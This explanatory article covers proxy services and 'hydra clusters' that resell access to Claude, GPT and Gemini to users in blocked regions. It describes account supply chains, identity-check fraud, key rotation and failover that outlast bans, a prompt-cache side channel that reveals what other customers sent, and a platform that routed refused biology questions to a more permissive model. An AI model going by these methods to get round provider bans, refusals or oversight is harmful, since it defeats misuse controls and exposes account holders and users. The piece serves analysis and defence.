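# Proxy services and "hydra clusters": how blocked users stay connected to US AI models

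## Who is blocked from US AI models and what a proxy service sells

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the US companies behind the Claude, GPT and Gemini families of AI models, do not serve mainland China, Russia and some other places. Anthropic also refuses companies elsewhere whose controlling owners are in those places. Proxy services have grown up to meet the continuing demand there. A proxy service resells access to a US company's models without that company's permission, by passing its customers' requests through accounts that do not belong to those customers. The trade is most visible in China, where developers call the servers that carry it "transfer stations" (中转站). Such a service spreads its customers over many accounts, so they hardly notice when one account closes. Anthropic named this design a "hydra cluster" in February 2026.

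### Accounts, keys and tokens

Most people use a model like Claude through a website or an app. Software uses an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send requests to the model and receive its answers. The provider, the company that runs the model, ties each request to an account with a holder, a payment method and a history. The software identifies the account to charge by attaching a key, a long secret string that works much like a password. The key proves only that the sender has it, so anyone who obtains it can charge requests to the account. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the customer is responsible for everything that happens under its account.

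Providers usually charge for API use by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. They count the tokens in the request and the answer and bill both at published rates. A subscription instead costs a flat monthly fee for use up to some limit, and a heavy user can get far more use from it than the same money would buy by the token. Zilan Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab who has studied the Chinese resale market, describes operators who exploit this difference by splitting one $200 Claude subscription among several customers.

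### Who is refused, and by whom

Anthropic keeps a list of supported countries and treats all others as unsupported. 72news.ru's *Создатель нейросети Claude запретил доступ компаниям из России* (2026) names the main unsupported countries: Russia, Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Syria, Cuba, Venezuela, Afghanistan, Myanmar and Yemen. The list applies to private users as well as businesses, through Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service*.

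A company that can open an office in another country can easily get round restrictions based on a list of countries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), dated 4 September (press reports give the 5th), targets this workaround. It bars organisations controlled by an unsupported jurisdiction wherever they operate, including any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such places. Anthropic gave two main reasons. The first was that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, whatever their staff would prefer. The second was that such companies could use Claude to advance their own models through distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another.

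Nicholas Cook, a lawyer with long experience in China, told AFP that this was the first formal, public ban of its kind by a major US AI company and that he expected its commercial effect to be modest. An Anthropic executive estimated that the rule would affect revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns*, which carried the AFP report. If that estimate is right, the subsidiaries were already substantial customers.

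A revised version of the policy took effect on 12 November 2026. According to Vedomosti's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026), the policy excludes companies registered or headquartered in an unsupported country, and companies majority-controlled by people or entities from one, even if their employees work where Claude is sold. It covers the apps, the API, authorised resellers and cloud platforms (third-party services such as Amazon Bedrock that also sell access to Claude). Some Russian outlets reported a new ban. the-geek.ru's *Anthropic не вводила новый запрет на Claude для россиян* (2026) corrected them, citing Anthropic's explanation on 8 October that the text only clarified the 2025 rules and that nationality alone is not a reason to refuse access. A Russian citizen who lives in a supported country and works for an independent local firm may use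 Claude. Enforcement seems less consistent than these rules suggest. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026), some users say they kept their accounts after identity checks with a Chinese passport, and others say they passed a check but still lost the account.

OpenAI also publishes a list of supported countries for its API, which omits mainland China, Hong Kong, Russia and Iran. It warns that "accessing or offering access" outside the listed countries may lead to a block, so the rule covers resellers as well as users. For some time OpenAI applied the rule loosely, and developers in China could build on the API even though the Chinese government blocked the ChatGPT app. In June 2024 OpenAI notified them that this would stop, which BNN Bloomberg (2024) described as enforcing an existing policy. The block took effect on 9 July 2024 for mainland China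 and Hong Kong. Wency Chen, who covered the notice for the *South China Morning Post*, wrote that developers there already needed proxies to reach OpenAI's models, so the use of proxies predates the current trade in Claude access.

Google leaves mainland China, Hong Kong and Russia off its list of places where the Gemini API is available, but it directs readers outside the listed places to Vertex AI, its cloud platform. It sets availability for the Gemini app separately. Caixin Global's *Google to Open Gemini to All Users in Hong Kong* (2026) reported in March that the Gemini web app would open to everyone in the city, but Hong Kong is still not on the API list.

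OpenAI and Google restrict access based on where the customer is. Anthropic also considers who owns the customer, and says it is the only frontier AI company that restricts sales to Chinese-controlled firms abroad, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*. Under the published rules, the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group can buy from OpenAI but not from Anthropic.

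### Company policy or US law?

Reports on this market often describe the blocks as acts of the US government. Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency payments, states in *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) that the government bars users and companies in China from tools like Claude and ChatGPT, and calls the proxy trade a way around export controls. In *中國AI黑市繞道串接美頂級模型 四成交易用加密幣洗錢付款*, a Taiwanese press report, 方 (2026) repeats the claim and adds that US export controls also cover access to frontier models through cloud APIs.

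In China's case, the evidence suggests that the companies chose to block access and were not legally required to. Anthropic presents its exclusion of the country as its own decision, made for national security reasons. OpenAI spoke of regions it does "not support", and GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China* noted in 2024 that no US or Chinese government action had forced the company to block access. The Financial Times investigated how Chinese companies reached Claude through subsidiaries, cloud platforms and personal subscriptions. According to The Free Press Journal's summary, these practices broke Anthropic's terms but reportedly neither US nor Chinese law. A single legal ban would also be unlikely to produce the differences between the companies' lists of supported countries. OpenAI serves Afghanistan and Myanmar, Google serves Venezuela, and Anthropic serves none of the three.

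US law does play a role in two cases. First, Anthropic's commercial terms have a clause, separate from the one on supported regions, that forbids customers to give access to people, entities or countries under US sanctions, so company policy and law overlap for Iran and North Korea. Second, the WIRED article *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* reports that Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026 and withdrew it days later in response to new US export controls. But Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide, and it had already excluded China.

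The confusion is understandable, since the US does restrict exports of advanced chips to China and Anthropic itself argues that distillation undermines those restrictions. It matters all the same for anyone who wants to counter the trade. Where the only rule is a company's terms, the ordinary penalty is a closed account, and the company has to find the account first. (Some of what goes on around the trade, such as payment with stolen cards, is a crime whatever the terms provide.)

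### The path of one request

Suppose a developer in Shanghai wants Claude to find a bug in her program. She has bought credit from a proxy service in yuan, through WeChat or Alipay. Her coding tool sends its requests to the service's relay, a server outside China, instead of to Anthropic.

The relay receives everything the model will need: her question, the relevant parts of her code, and often the results of earlier steps. The relay's operator can read and keep all of this. The operator also knows at least her network address and the payment she made. The relay then picks an account from its pool, the set of accounts it spreads its customers across, and forwards the request under that account.

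Anthropic receives a request that seems to come from the relay's location and from the account's stated holder. It can read the text, since the model has to process it, and it can see the account's history and payment details. It cannot see the developer's name or address unless something in the request reveals them. It runs the model, charges the account and returns the answer to the relay, which sends it to the developer in Shanghai.

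Only the proxy operator sees both ends of the exchange. The developer sees an answer with the name of the model she asked for, but as Qian points out, she cannot verify that this model wrote it, and some services quietly substitute a cheaper one. She also cannot tell what happens to her code after it passes through the relay.

The provider still runs the model and can refuse a dangerous request based on its content, so Qian overstates a little in concluding that the operator, and no longer the provider, controls inference (the running of the model) for these users. But the provider can no longer link an account to a person, and much of its enforcement depends on that link. When it suspends an account for misuse, the person responsible may return moments later through another one. The same account history also contains ordinary requests from people who were blocked only because of where they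 live.

### VPNs, shared logins and lawful aggregators

Other arrangements look like a proxy service from the outside but differ in whose account the request uses and who bears the loss when the provider closes that account.

| Arrangement | Account in use | What the provider sees | Who bears a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPN | The user's own | A customer who seems to be in another country | The user |
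| Resale of a single account | One account, bought from a seller | One customer, under someone else's details | The buyer |
| Lawful aggregator | The aggregator's, under an agreement | A known business partner | The aggregator |
| Proxy service | Any of many in a pool | Many customers with no obvious connection | The operator, who replaces the account |

A virtual private network, or VPN, routes a user's traffic through a server in another country, which hides the user's location. The user still has to open an account with a foreign phone number and payment method, and keep it active. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* reports that this is generally enough for ChatGPT, but that Anthropic bans accounts it suspects are under Chinese control, often without warning. Large companies have used this method too. ByteDance reportedly reimbursed engineers for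 personal Claude subscriptions that they accessed by VPN.

Sellers on the shopping site Taobao and the messaging service Telegram offer ready-made accounts, so buyers don't have to register themselves. But if the provider bans the account a week later, the buyer has to find another. A proxy service takes on that risk. Its customers pay for answers without needing to know which account produced them, and they keep their access when the provider bans an account.

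Proxy services are hardest to distinguish from aggregators, businesses that offer many providers' models through one API, because the two use much the same technology. Qian gives OpenRouter as an example of a legitimate aggregator, distinguished by its open agreements with providers and its standard prices. Under Anthropic's commercial terms, a customer may build Claude into a product for its own users but may not resell the service itself without Anthropic's express approval. That approval does not allow a reseller to serve China, because Anthropic's regional policy also covers access through authorised resellers.

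### Relays under Chinese law

According to Qian, China's rules make it illegal to provide an AI service without filing it with the authorities and passing a security assessment, and relays are technically not allowed there either, just as selling VPN services is not. This is consistent with the Financial Times finding that Chinese companies using Claude broke no Chinese law, because the registration rules apply to those who offer AI services to others.

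Small AI businesses in China often skip registration without punishment, and most relays do the same. Qian thinks the government currently has little desire to cut Chinese developers off from advanced US models, though operators face more risk as their businesses grow. Some resellers barely hide. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes an ordinary office building in Beijing's Haidian District, home to universities and technology firms, where one occupant counted six of about 30 tenants selling access to Claude and similar models. This suggests that these tenants have little fear of a raid, though one person's count of one building can't show how large the market is.

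### The "hydra cluster"

The term "hydra cluster" comes from Anthropic's statement *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), which accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of extracting Claude's capabilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It also describes the commercial proxy services through which Anthropic believes the companies gained access. Anthropic uses the term for a sprawling network of fraudulent accounts that distributes traffic across its own API and third-party cloud platforms. An account is fraudulent here if someone opened it with false details or a stolen payment method, or if someone other than its stated holder uses it in breach of the terms.

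A hydra cluster is named after the serpent in Greek myth that grew new heads where Heracles cut one off. The name fits because new accounts replace banned ones and the network has no single point of failure. Using several cloud platforms makes the network harder to shut down, since a customer of Amazon Bedrock or Google Vertex AI holds an account with the cloud company, and a ban on Anthropic's own API does not necessarily affect that account.

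In Anthropic's largest example, a single proxy network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. This figure has become the standard illustration of scale, but it comes from a company that argues publicly for tighter controls on China and whose terms the network broke. Anthropic did not name the network or explain how it grouped the accounts together. The number of accounts also doesn't indicate how many customers the network had. Anthropic did not state how far these accounts overlap with the 24,000 in the three campaigns, so the 20,000 can't be added to that total or treated as a share of it.

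MITRE, a US non-profit that documents attack methods for people who defend computer systems, has since added *AI Service Proxies* (AML.T0008.005) to ATLAS, its catalogue of attack techniques that involve AI. The entry covers commercial services that resell access to AI models. Besides distillation, it lists generating commands for cyberattacks and writing targeted phishing messages as uses of these services. It adds that some operators use accounts hijacked from victims to provide access. MITRE cites Anthropic for how traffic is spread over accounts and clouds, so the entry is not independent evidence of a hydra cluster.

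Anthropic's statement and a White House memo of April 2026, which mentioned "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", both present proxies as a tool that a few Chinese laboratories deliberately use to copy US models. Qian objects to this framing. In Qian's research, the laboratories are a handful of customers in a much larger market of students, professors, hobbyists and working programmers, most of whom want a good coding assistant they can afford. Anthropic's own example fits Qian's description better than Anthropic's, because the network of 20,000 accounts carried other customers' requests along with the distillation traffic.

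## Where the accounts come from

A relay needs a steady supply of accounts, and its operator usually buys them from someone else. Qian, writing in the newsletter ChinaTalk in May 2026, describes a supply chain in which separate businesses produce the accounts, run the relay and sell to the final customer. She relied on public developer discussions, desk research and informal conversations, so her description is a better guide to how the trade is organised than to how many accounts each source supplies.

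### From account merchant to developer

The supply chain starts with account merchants, who register accounts in bulk or acquire existing ones. Other suppliers provide foreign phone numbers for sign-up codes, payment cards that work for overseas billing, and network connections outside China. Some technical specialists study the AI provider's software and watch for changes in how it detects abuse. Merchants also reuse email addresses and identity details from earlier cryptocurrency or e-commerce businesses, according to *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매* (안, 2026), a ZDNet Korea column that combines Qian's research with The Information's reporting. They pay with cards topped up in USDT, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar.

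The relay operator is in the middle of the supply chain and has to keep the pool stocked with accounts. Its customers are individual developers, firms that send internal work through the relay, and app makers who build the access into their own products. Secondary resellers also buy access wholesale and sell it to individuals on Taobao, so a student who buys from one may be dealing with someone who has never handled an account.

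Qian found that almost nobody runs the full chain and most participants run one or two links. This is probably largely because registering thousands of accounts takes different skills from running a server or answering customers' complaints. Many suppliers also have plenty of business outside AI. Anton Dek, a Cambridge researcher who studies the market in phone verification, says one SIM card can be used for hundreds of platforms. A relay that bought its own SIM cards and used them only for Claude would waste most of their value.

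This division of labour makes the trade hard to shut down. When a provider closes one relay's accounts, the relay's upstream merchants still have stock and its customers still want access. Qian thinks a replacement relay can start within hours, and 안 reports that separate businesses specialise in replacing banned accounts within 24 hours. The phone-number suppliers would survive even if every relay closed, because they could still sell to spammers and scammers.

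A market with many sellers can depend on a few suppliers. In *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013) studied 27 merchants who sold fake Twitter accounts. They found that one freelance seller's accounts matched the registration patterns of nine other merchants, and that several merchants changed their patterns at about the same time. They concluded that the merchants either used the same software or resold one another's stock. Either way, a defender who recognises one pattern can find accounts from many sellers.

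The accounts that reach Claude show signs of similar sharing. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that the company attributes to Alibaba. After Anthropic banned those accounts, the traffic moved to a second pool, where some accounts had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. If Anthropic's attribution is right, competing laboratories were buying from the same networks.

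Anthropic also describes an exception to Qian's rule. It alleges that MiniMax built its own proxy service through a shell company that does not disclose the connection. The service sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but to no Chinese ones, including MiniMax's own, and Anthropic infers that MiniMax set it up to collect training data. That would put the relay and a buyer of its records under one owner. (안, who discloses a business tie to MiniMax, reports the allegation without disputing it.)

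### What each source costs and who bears the loss

A relay's operator may have paid full price for one account in a pool and nothing for another, though the accounts may look alike to customers. The person or company that bears the loss also varies.

| Source of access | Main cost to the operator | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Free trial credit | Registering each account | The company that gave the credit |
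| Startup and education discounts | Qualifying for the discount, or buying from someone who has | The company that gave the discount |
| Shared subscriptions | The full monthly fee | The provider, which supplies more use than it priced for |
| Unused quota | A payment to the account holder | The provider; the holder also risks a ban |
| Stolen cards | Little or nothing beyond the card details | The cardholder, the bank or the provider |
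| Stolen API keys | Stealing or buying the key | The key's owner, who gets the bill |
| Enterprise contracts through shell companies | Setting up the company and paying the contract price | Possibly nobody financially; the provider loses control over who uses the model |

Free credit is the simplest source and the smallest per account. Qian reports that merchants register accounts in bulk to collect the $5 that Anthropic gives new API users. Anthropic also offers individual startups between $25,000 and $100,000 in credit, according to Okta, a company that sells login and identity software. One successful startup application can therefore be worth as much as 20,000 trial accounts. But the applicant has to persuade a reviewer, while a bulk registrant only has to get past automated checks.

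Free trials at smaller companies attract this kind of abuse too. Okta found more than 105,000 automated sign-up attempts from 251 network addresses in an AI video company's records between June 2023 and July 2026. Okta judged it highly probable that users in China were among those signing up, because the records prominently featured a Chinese email service and VPNs popular in China. Other sign-ups came from opportunists around the world, and some sellers offered access to the service on criminal forums.

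An operator who splits a $200 Claude plan has still paid Anthropic the full price. An account holder who uses only half of an allowance can sell the other half, and the provider then has to run the model for requests it would not otherwise have received. Qian calls these sources, along with trial credit and discounts, relatively "innocent". They break the provider's terms, but no third party is charged for the usage.

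Operators can add accounts opened with stolen cards to a pool at almost no cost, and Qian says it is difficult to verify how large a share of the supply these accounts make up. This share matters in judging the trade as a whole because a pool of split subscriptions is mainly a commercial dispute, while a pool of stolen cards is organised fraud. Anthropic states that proxy services create thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen cards, and that they often use API keys stolen from legitimate companies and individuals. It does not say what proportion of accounts come from each source either.

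A stolen key gives the thief an established account with a genuine payment record. Anthropic describes an intrusion in which criminals took a victim's AI keys from the victim's software vendors, then used one for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. The thieves did not sell the key to a relay, but the case shows that a stolen key can keep working for weeks. The owner may also face more than a large bill, because the provider's records will link the owner's account to the attacks.

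The Indian news outlet DT Next reports that resellers have responded to tighter controls by creating shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States, which then sign enterprise contracts with Anthropic or Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. DT Next relied on a South Korean newspaper's account of an investigation by The Information, and its report includes no company names or contract values. The claim is still plausible, because Anthropic can apply its ownership rule only if it knows who controls the customer, and a shell company hides that. These customers may also pay in full, so the provider can't rely on unpaid bills or disputed charges to identify them.

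### Two services that ran on free credit

Okta's researchers also found more than half a dozen resale services through underground forums and messaging platforms, and examined how two of them got their supply. Okta sells tools against fraudulent sign-ups and recommends them in its study, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

The first service explained its low prices in its advertising. It said it bought accounts that came with bonus credit from cloud platforms, such as the $100 that AWS gives new customers, who can spend it on Claude through Amazon Bedrock. The service added these accounts to a pool and charged customers 5–15% of the official price per token. In July 2026 Amazon was offering new customers a second $100 for completing certain activities, so each account could provide up to $200 of credit.

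Okta confirmed that Amazon's offer existed and thought someone had probably registered the accounts fraudulently, but it did not trace any account back to its registration. The explanation therefore rests largely on the operator's own statement, and an operator who wants customers has a reason to mention free credit and keep quiet about stolen cards. The statement fits Qian's supply chain, since this operator bought accounts and did not claim to make them.

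The service's operators had left a status page open to anyone through a configuration mistake. It listed 881 registered users, 872 of them active. Okta doesn't explain what the service counted as active, but a rate of 99% suggests a loose definition, so the number of regular paying customers could be much lower.

The second service claimed to run on credit for startups. Its documentation included a sample answer from the model, and Okta noticed that the answer's identifier had a form typical of Google's Vertex AI. Google offers AI startups up to $350,000 in credit, so a single approved application could supply a small service for a long time. But when Okta tested the service, none of the answers had that kind of identifier. The link to Google therefore comes from one example in the documentation, which may have been out of date, and the link to startup credit comes from the operator's claim.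 The service also exposed its totals for registered and active users, both of which were below 1,000.

These services show that a relay can work with a few hundred customers and no obvious backing from a laboratory or a state. They may not be typical of the trade in China. Okta notes that Chinese-language services appear to be more numerous and much larger than the English-language ones that criminals advertise.

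Okta also found a seller offering accounts at the AI video company for $40 each. The seller said that a "created" account would last longer than a hacked one, whose real owner might notice, and promised that it would become a paid membership after the trial. Okta concluded that the promise was false and found that the seller had a history of cheating customers. Relay operators who buy from strangers face the same risk. In the Twitter market, eight merchants tried to sell Thomas and colleagues 3,317 duplicate accounts, and one tried to sell them the same thousand accounts three times.

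### The people whose names are on the accounts

Sellers also get around identity verification, sometimes by using real people's identities. Cheng interviewed some of these people in late 2026 for *The Indonesians Paid $1 to Open Claude Accounts for Chinese Strangers*. A 24-year-old woman earned 16,000 rupiah, about $1, for opening an account and buying a subscription with details brokers gave her. She estimated that this was 3% of her monthly income. A university student who had done the same work later recruited about 20 others and received a little over $1 for each job they completed. Neither knew who would use the accounts.

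One broker told Cheng that the people he used for Claude were mostly the same people overseas who had earlier passed identity checks for cryptocurrency exchanges. His customers include individuals who want one or two accounts and relay operators who order in batches. He is a good example of Qian's specialised supplier, selling one service to several industries.

A dollar is little compensation for the risk the recruits take. If a relay's customer uses an account for fraud, the provider's records point first to the person who passed the check. Qian warns that others can later use the same face and documents to open fraudulent bank accounts, invent employment records or produce deepfakes, while the original person bears the legal and reputational consequences. She presents these as possibilities and does not cite a case involving a Claude recruit. She does cite a documented precedent in the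 black market around Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that scanned people's eyes to confirm that they were human. Sellers in that market offered scans collected in Cambodia and Kenya for less than $30.

Recruits' consent is also limited, because they may agree to complete one check without understanding that a stranger will use the account for months or that someone may keep their documents. Bagong Suyanto, an Indonesian sociologist, told Cheng that people who do informal work often don't ask who is paying, especially when the sum is small.

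### How enforcement changes the price of an account

The best evidence of how account merchants react to enforcement comes from older markets, because researchers have tracked them over long periods. With Twitter's permission, Thomas and colleagues bought 121,027 fake accounts over ten months in 2012 and 2013, at a median price of four cents each. Merchants delivered 70% of orders within a day, and individual merchants' prices barely changed.

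The researchers found that extra steps at registration raised prices. Accounts with a confirmed email address cost an average of $47 per thousand, about 56% more than the $30 charged for accounts without one. Phone verification had a much larger effect. They report that phone-verified Facebook and Google accounts cost up to 150 times as much as unverified Twitter accounts, although this compares different platforms. On Facebook, merchants asked about 10 cents for an unverified account and between 45 cents and $1.50 for a verified one, or 4.5 to 15 times as much. The researchers could test the accounts they bought only on Twitter, so some of the offers for other platforms may have been scams.

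The researchers used their purchases to identify the merchants' registration patterns, and Twitter then suspended an estimated 95% of the accounts the 27 merchants had registered. The researchers immediately ordered 14,067 more accounts, and 90% were suspended on arrival. Of those bought two weeks later, 54% were. The researchers saw no appreciable price rise or delivery delays during this period.

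The listed price understates the effect of the suspension because many of the accounts sold were dead. If an account costs four cents and nine in ten are dead, a buyer who gets no replacements pays 40 cents for each one that works. When 54% are dead, each working account costs about nine cents, so most of the increase had disappeared within two weeks. The suspension destroyed the merchants' stock, but they could still make more accounts at the same cost. Thomas and colleagues concluded that lasting disruption would require making registration more expensive and detecting these accounts at sign-up.

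The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduces an index of what sellers charge to receive the text message that confirms a new account. The accompanying study in *Science*, *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. Over the year to July 2025, the average price of a phone verification was $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but 26 cents in the United States, 10 cents in the United Kingdom and 8 cents in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID.

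A high price in one country protects a platform only if buyers need a number from that country. The Cambridge team found evidence of this need in verification prices, which rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp in the month before national elections. Both apps show the user's phone number, so someone who wants to pass as a local voter needs a local number. The researchers found no such pattern for Facebook, where an account from one country works well enough in another. Russia's ban on third-party account registration also had a local effect. Sellers stopped offering Russian verifications in September 2025, but those based in Russia kept selling numbers from other countries.

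Claude accounts seem closer to Facebook's case. A relay's customers never see the phone number behind an account and have no reason to care which supported country it comes from. Strict SIM rules in one of those countries would do little to reduce the supply of accounts.

Identity verification has pushed the price up further. According to Cheng, the cheapest offer on one price-comparison site in November 2026 for getting a Claude account through the check was 65 yuan, a little under $10. That is dozens of times the average price of a phone verification in the United States. One seller warned that Anthropic might ban the account immediately afterwards and that there would be no refund, so a working account probably costs more than the advertised price.

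How much this cost matters to an operator depends on what the account is worth. A $10 check costs twice as much as the $5 trial credit it would unlock, so bulk registration for that credit is unprofitable wherever Anthropic applies the check. The same check adds only 5% to the first month of a $200 subscription, and almost nothing to the cost of a startup grant or an enterprise contract.

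## How requests are spread over a pool and how the pool survives bans

An account is worth buying for a proxy service only if it earns back its price before the provider closes it. How much it earns depends on the relay, which divides customers' requests among the accounts in the pool, moves requests away from accounts that are banned or otherwise stop working, and adds new accounts to replace them. Large websites similarly spread visitors over many servers and drop any that fail, and lawful aggregators do much the same with model providers.

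### Dividing the load

Providers limit how much an account can send per minute, and subscriptions also have an allowance over a longer period, so one account can't serve hundreds of busy programmers. A relay with many accounts can combine their limits, and each account's traffic stays closer to what one customer might send.

In the DeepSeek campaign that Anthropic described in February 2026, accounts with shared payment methods sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns. Anthropic interpreted this as "load balancing" to increase throughput, improve reliability and avoid detection. Small pools work the same way. According to Anthropic, the Chinese AI company Zhipu rotated through 273 fraudulent accounts over ten days.

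The rule for choosing an account can be very simple. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 513 open-source projects that turn the free use offered in AI companies' apps and websites into an API. It traced 1,588 paths that a request could take through this software, and 304 of them (about 19%) selected or rotated accounts. One project picks an account at random for each new request. Another takes the first account with some allowance left, so it uses up one account before moving to the next. Most of these projects have almost no following, and the study left out paths that rely only on paid subscriptions or developer APIs. The 19% figure therefore can't be applied to commercial relays, which could hardly operate without a pool.

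*KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer comparison. It tested five open-source gateways, which are programs that accept requests from many customers and pass them on to model providers. By default, all five spread requests over every provider key that could reach the requested model instead of tying each customer to a particular key, and three picked a key separately for each request. If each key belongs to a different account, a developer who asks ten questions in a row through such a gateway may use ten accounts without knowing it.

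### When an account or a route stops

An account can stop working because its quota runs out, its login expires, the provider has a technical fault, or the provider bans it. Hou and colleagues found that this kind of software responds differently to each. It may renew an expired login, wait out a temporary fault, or resend the request under another account when a quota is gone. They recorded retries or failover on 357 of the 1,588 paths, though some of those retries stay with the original account. Only 25 paths checked in advance whether an account was available or had any quota left, which suggests that most of this software detects that an account has stopped working by trying to use it.

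With these APIs, the customer's program usually sends the earlier part of the conversation along with each new question, so a second account can pick up where the first one stopped. The customer notices at most a short delay.

Operators have a commercial reason to keep their pools working well, since public lists in China rank prominent relays by current price and uptime, as Qian reports. Okta's *free tokens for sale* describes vendors who use gateways and online monitoring services to track their own availability. Qian adds that operators also take accounts out of use before the provider flags them, so some switches between accounts happen without any failure.

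Failover between accounts doesn't help if the whole route stops working, for example because the provider has learned to recognise the relay's traffic on its own API. A second route, such as a cloud platform, gives the relay somewhere else to send requests. It also adds capacity, because the accounts there have their own limits.

An Anthropic case study describes a platform, investigated in May 2026, that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from regions where Anthropic does not offer it. The platform's developers used accounts from grey-market resellers for their own programming work, while the scientists' requests went through a service with "zero data retention", meaning that no record of the exchange is kept. Anthropic banned all the accounts it had linked to the platform and worked with partners to take down the relays. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was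 using consumer subscriptions under new identities for development work. Meanwhile, the scientists continued to reach Claude through partner companies, a route that the bans did not close.

The same platform also used failover to avoid refusals, which it treated like outages. Its developers sent biology questions to a competitor's more permissive model when Claude would refuse them, and wrote a test that failed if such a question reached Claude.

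### What it costs to move a conversation

Changing accounts mid-conversation interferes with prompt caching. A model has to process the whole conversation each time the customer adds to it. To save work, a provider can store the processed form of the opening part and reuse it when the next request begins with the same text. The store belongs to one customer organisation, or to a smaller unit within it, so when the conversation moves to an unrelated account, the provider must process everything again.

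Sun and colleagues use representative prices in their modelling, with text read from the cache costing a tenth of the normal input price and text written to it costing 1.25 times the normal price. Suppose a coding session has built up 100,000 tokens of context. In the next request, that context costs as much as 10,000 tokens of normal input if the session stays on the same account, and 12.5 times as much, or 125,000 tokens, if it moves to another. Over ten requests, ignoring the growth of the conversation, the total is equivalent to 215,000 tokens if the session stays on one account and 1.25 million, nearly six times as much, if every request goes to a fresh account.

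Who bears this cost depends on how the relay charges. Qian describes customers who pay full price for context that would otherwise have been nearly free, and notes that outsiders can't easily tell whether an operator rotates accounts out of necessity or to run up the bill. A relay that keeps losing its caches also reaches its input limits sooner and needs more accounts for the same work, because Anthropic does not count text read from the cache towards an API customer's input limit.

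A relay can avoid most of the loss by keeping each conversation on the same account until that account stops working. But this concentrates heavy users' traffic on particular accounts, which reduces the benefit of spreading requests.

Customers who share an account can also find out whether another customer has sent a particular text. Sun and colleagues gave two customers of a gateway separate logins but a single provider key. The first customer sent a long text, and the second then sent the same text. With an OpenAI model, the second customer's usage report showed 1,408 tokens read from the cache, although that customer had never sent the text before. All five gateways leaked this way, with both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. A customer with a copy of a confidential document could use the same method to find out whether somebody else on the account is working with it.

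Recovering text that the snooper does not already have is much harder. On one commercial relay, the researchers reconstructed a planted sequence of eight words by choosing among four known candidates for each word, using 258 requests including controls. When they doubled the number of candidates, two runs stopped early because the cache results were unreliable.

The obvious remedy, giving every customer a separate key, removes the protection that a pool provides. When Sun and colleagues set up the gateways this way and made one customer's key fail, that customer received errors while the others carried on as normal. On a proxy service set up this way, customers would lose access when the accounts behind their keys were banned, which is the problem they pay the service to solve.

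### A simple model of replacement

Even if a relay handles failures well, its pool shrinks unless the operator adds new accounts. A simple mathematical model illustrates how many accounts a pool needs and when they are worth their cost. The pool of 20,000 accounts matches Anthropic's largest example, but the other figures are round numbers rather than measurements.

If a pool holds N accounts that last L days on average, its operator must replace N/L accounts a day to keep it the same size. A pool of 20,000 accounts that last 30 days on average needs about 667 new ones every day. Accounts that don't work when they arrive count as lasting zero days, so a bad batch from a merchant lowers the average and raises the number of replacements needed.

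Suppose an account costs c dollars to acquire and brings in m dollars a day after the operator's other running costs. It earns mL over its life, so it is worth buying if c is less than mL. A $5 account that earns $1 a day pays for itself in five days. The table applies these figures to the whole pool, which earns $20,000 a day before the operator pays for replacements.

| Mean life of an account | Replacements per day | Daily cost of replacements | Left over per day |
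|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 667 | $3,333 | $16,667 |
| 10 days | 2,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 5 days | 4,000 | $20,000 | $0 |
| 2 days | 10,000 | $50,000 | −$30,000 |

If a provider cuts the mean life of an account from 30 days to 10, the cost of replacements triples but the business stays profitable. The provider may therefore do a lot of work and see little change in the trade. Cutting the mean life further, from 10 days to 4, would make this pool run at a loss.

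Raising the cost of an account works through the same formula. A $10 identity check, for example, would raise the price of the $5 account to $15 and its break-even point to 15 days. Tripling the price costs the operator as much as cutting the account's life to a third, but the shorter life also strains the merchants, because somebody has to register, verify and deliver three times as many accounts.

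A provider can also influence the formula's daily margin, m. Strict limits on new accounts would lower it, though honest new customers would face the same limits. If the limits cut the relay's business through each account to a quarter, the $5 account would earn 25 cents a day and take 20 days to pay for itself.

How well these measures work depends on where the accounts come from. A $200 subscription that earns $20 a day breaks even after ten days, and an operator who loses it after three days without a refund is $140 down. An account opened with a stolen card may cost almost nothing. If it costs ten cents and earns $1 a day, it pays for itself in under three hours, so it is profitable even if it is banned after a day. A trial account is useless once its credit is spent, so a ban after that costs the operator nothing.

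A student who wants cheap help with homework will give up if prices rise far enough, but a laboratory collecting training data may value a day of access much more. If the laboratory pays more, m is higher and the operator can tolerate accounts that cost more and are banned sooner. Raising the operator's costs would then drive away ordinary users first and distillation campaigns last, even though Anthropic's public statements treat the campaigns as the priority.

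### Scattered bans and mass bans

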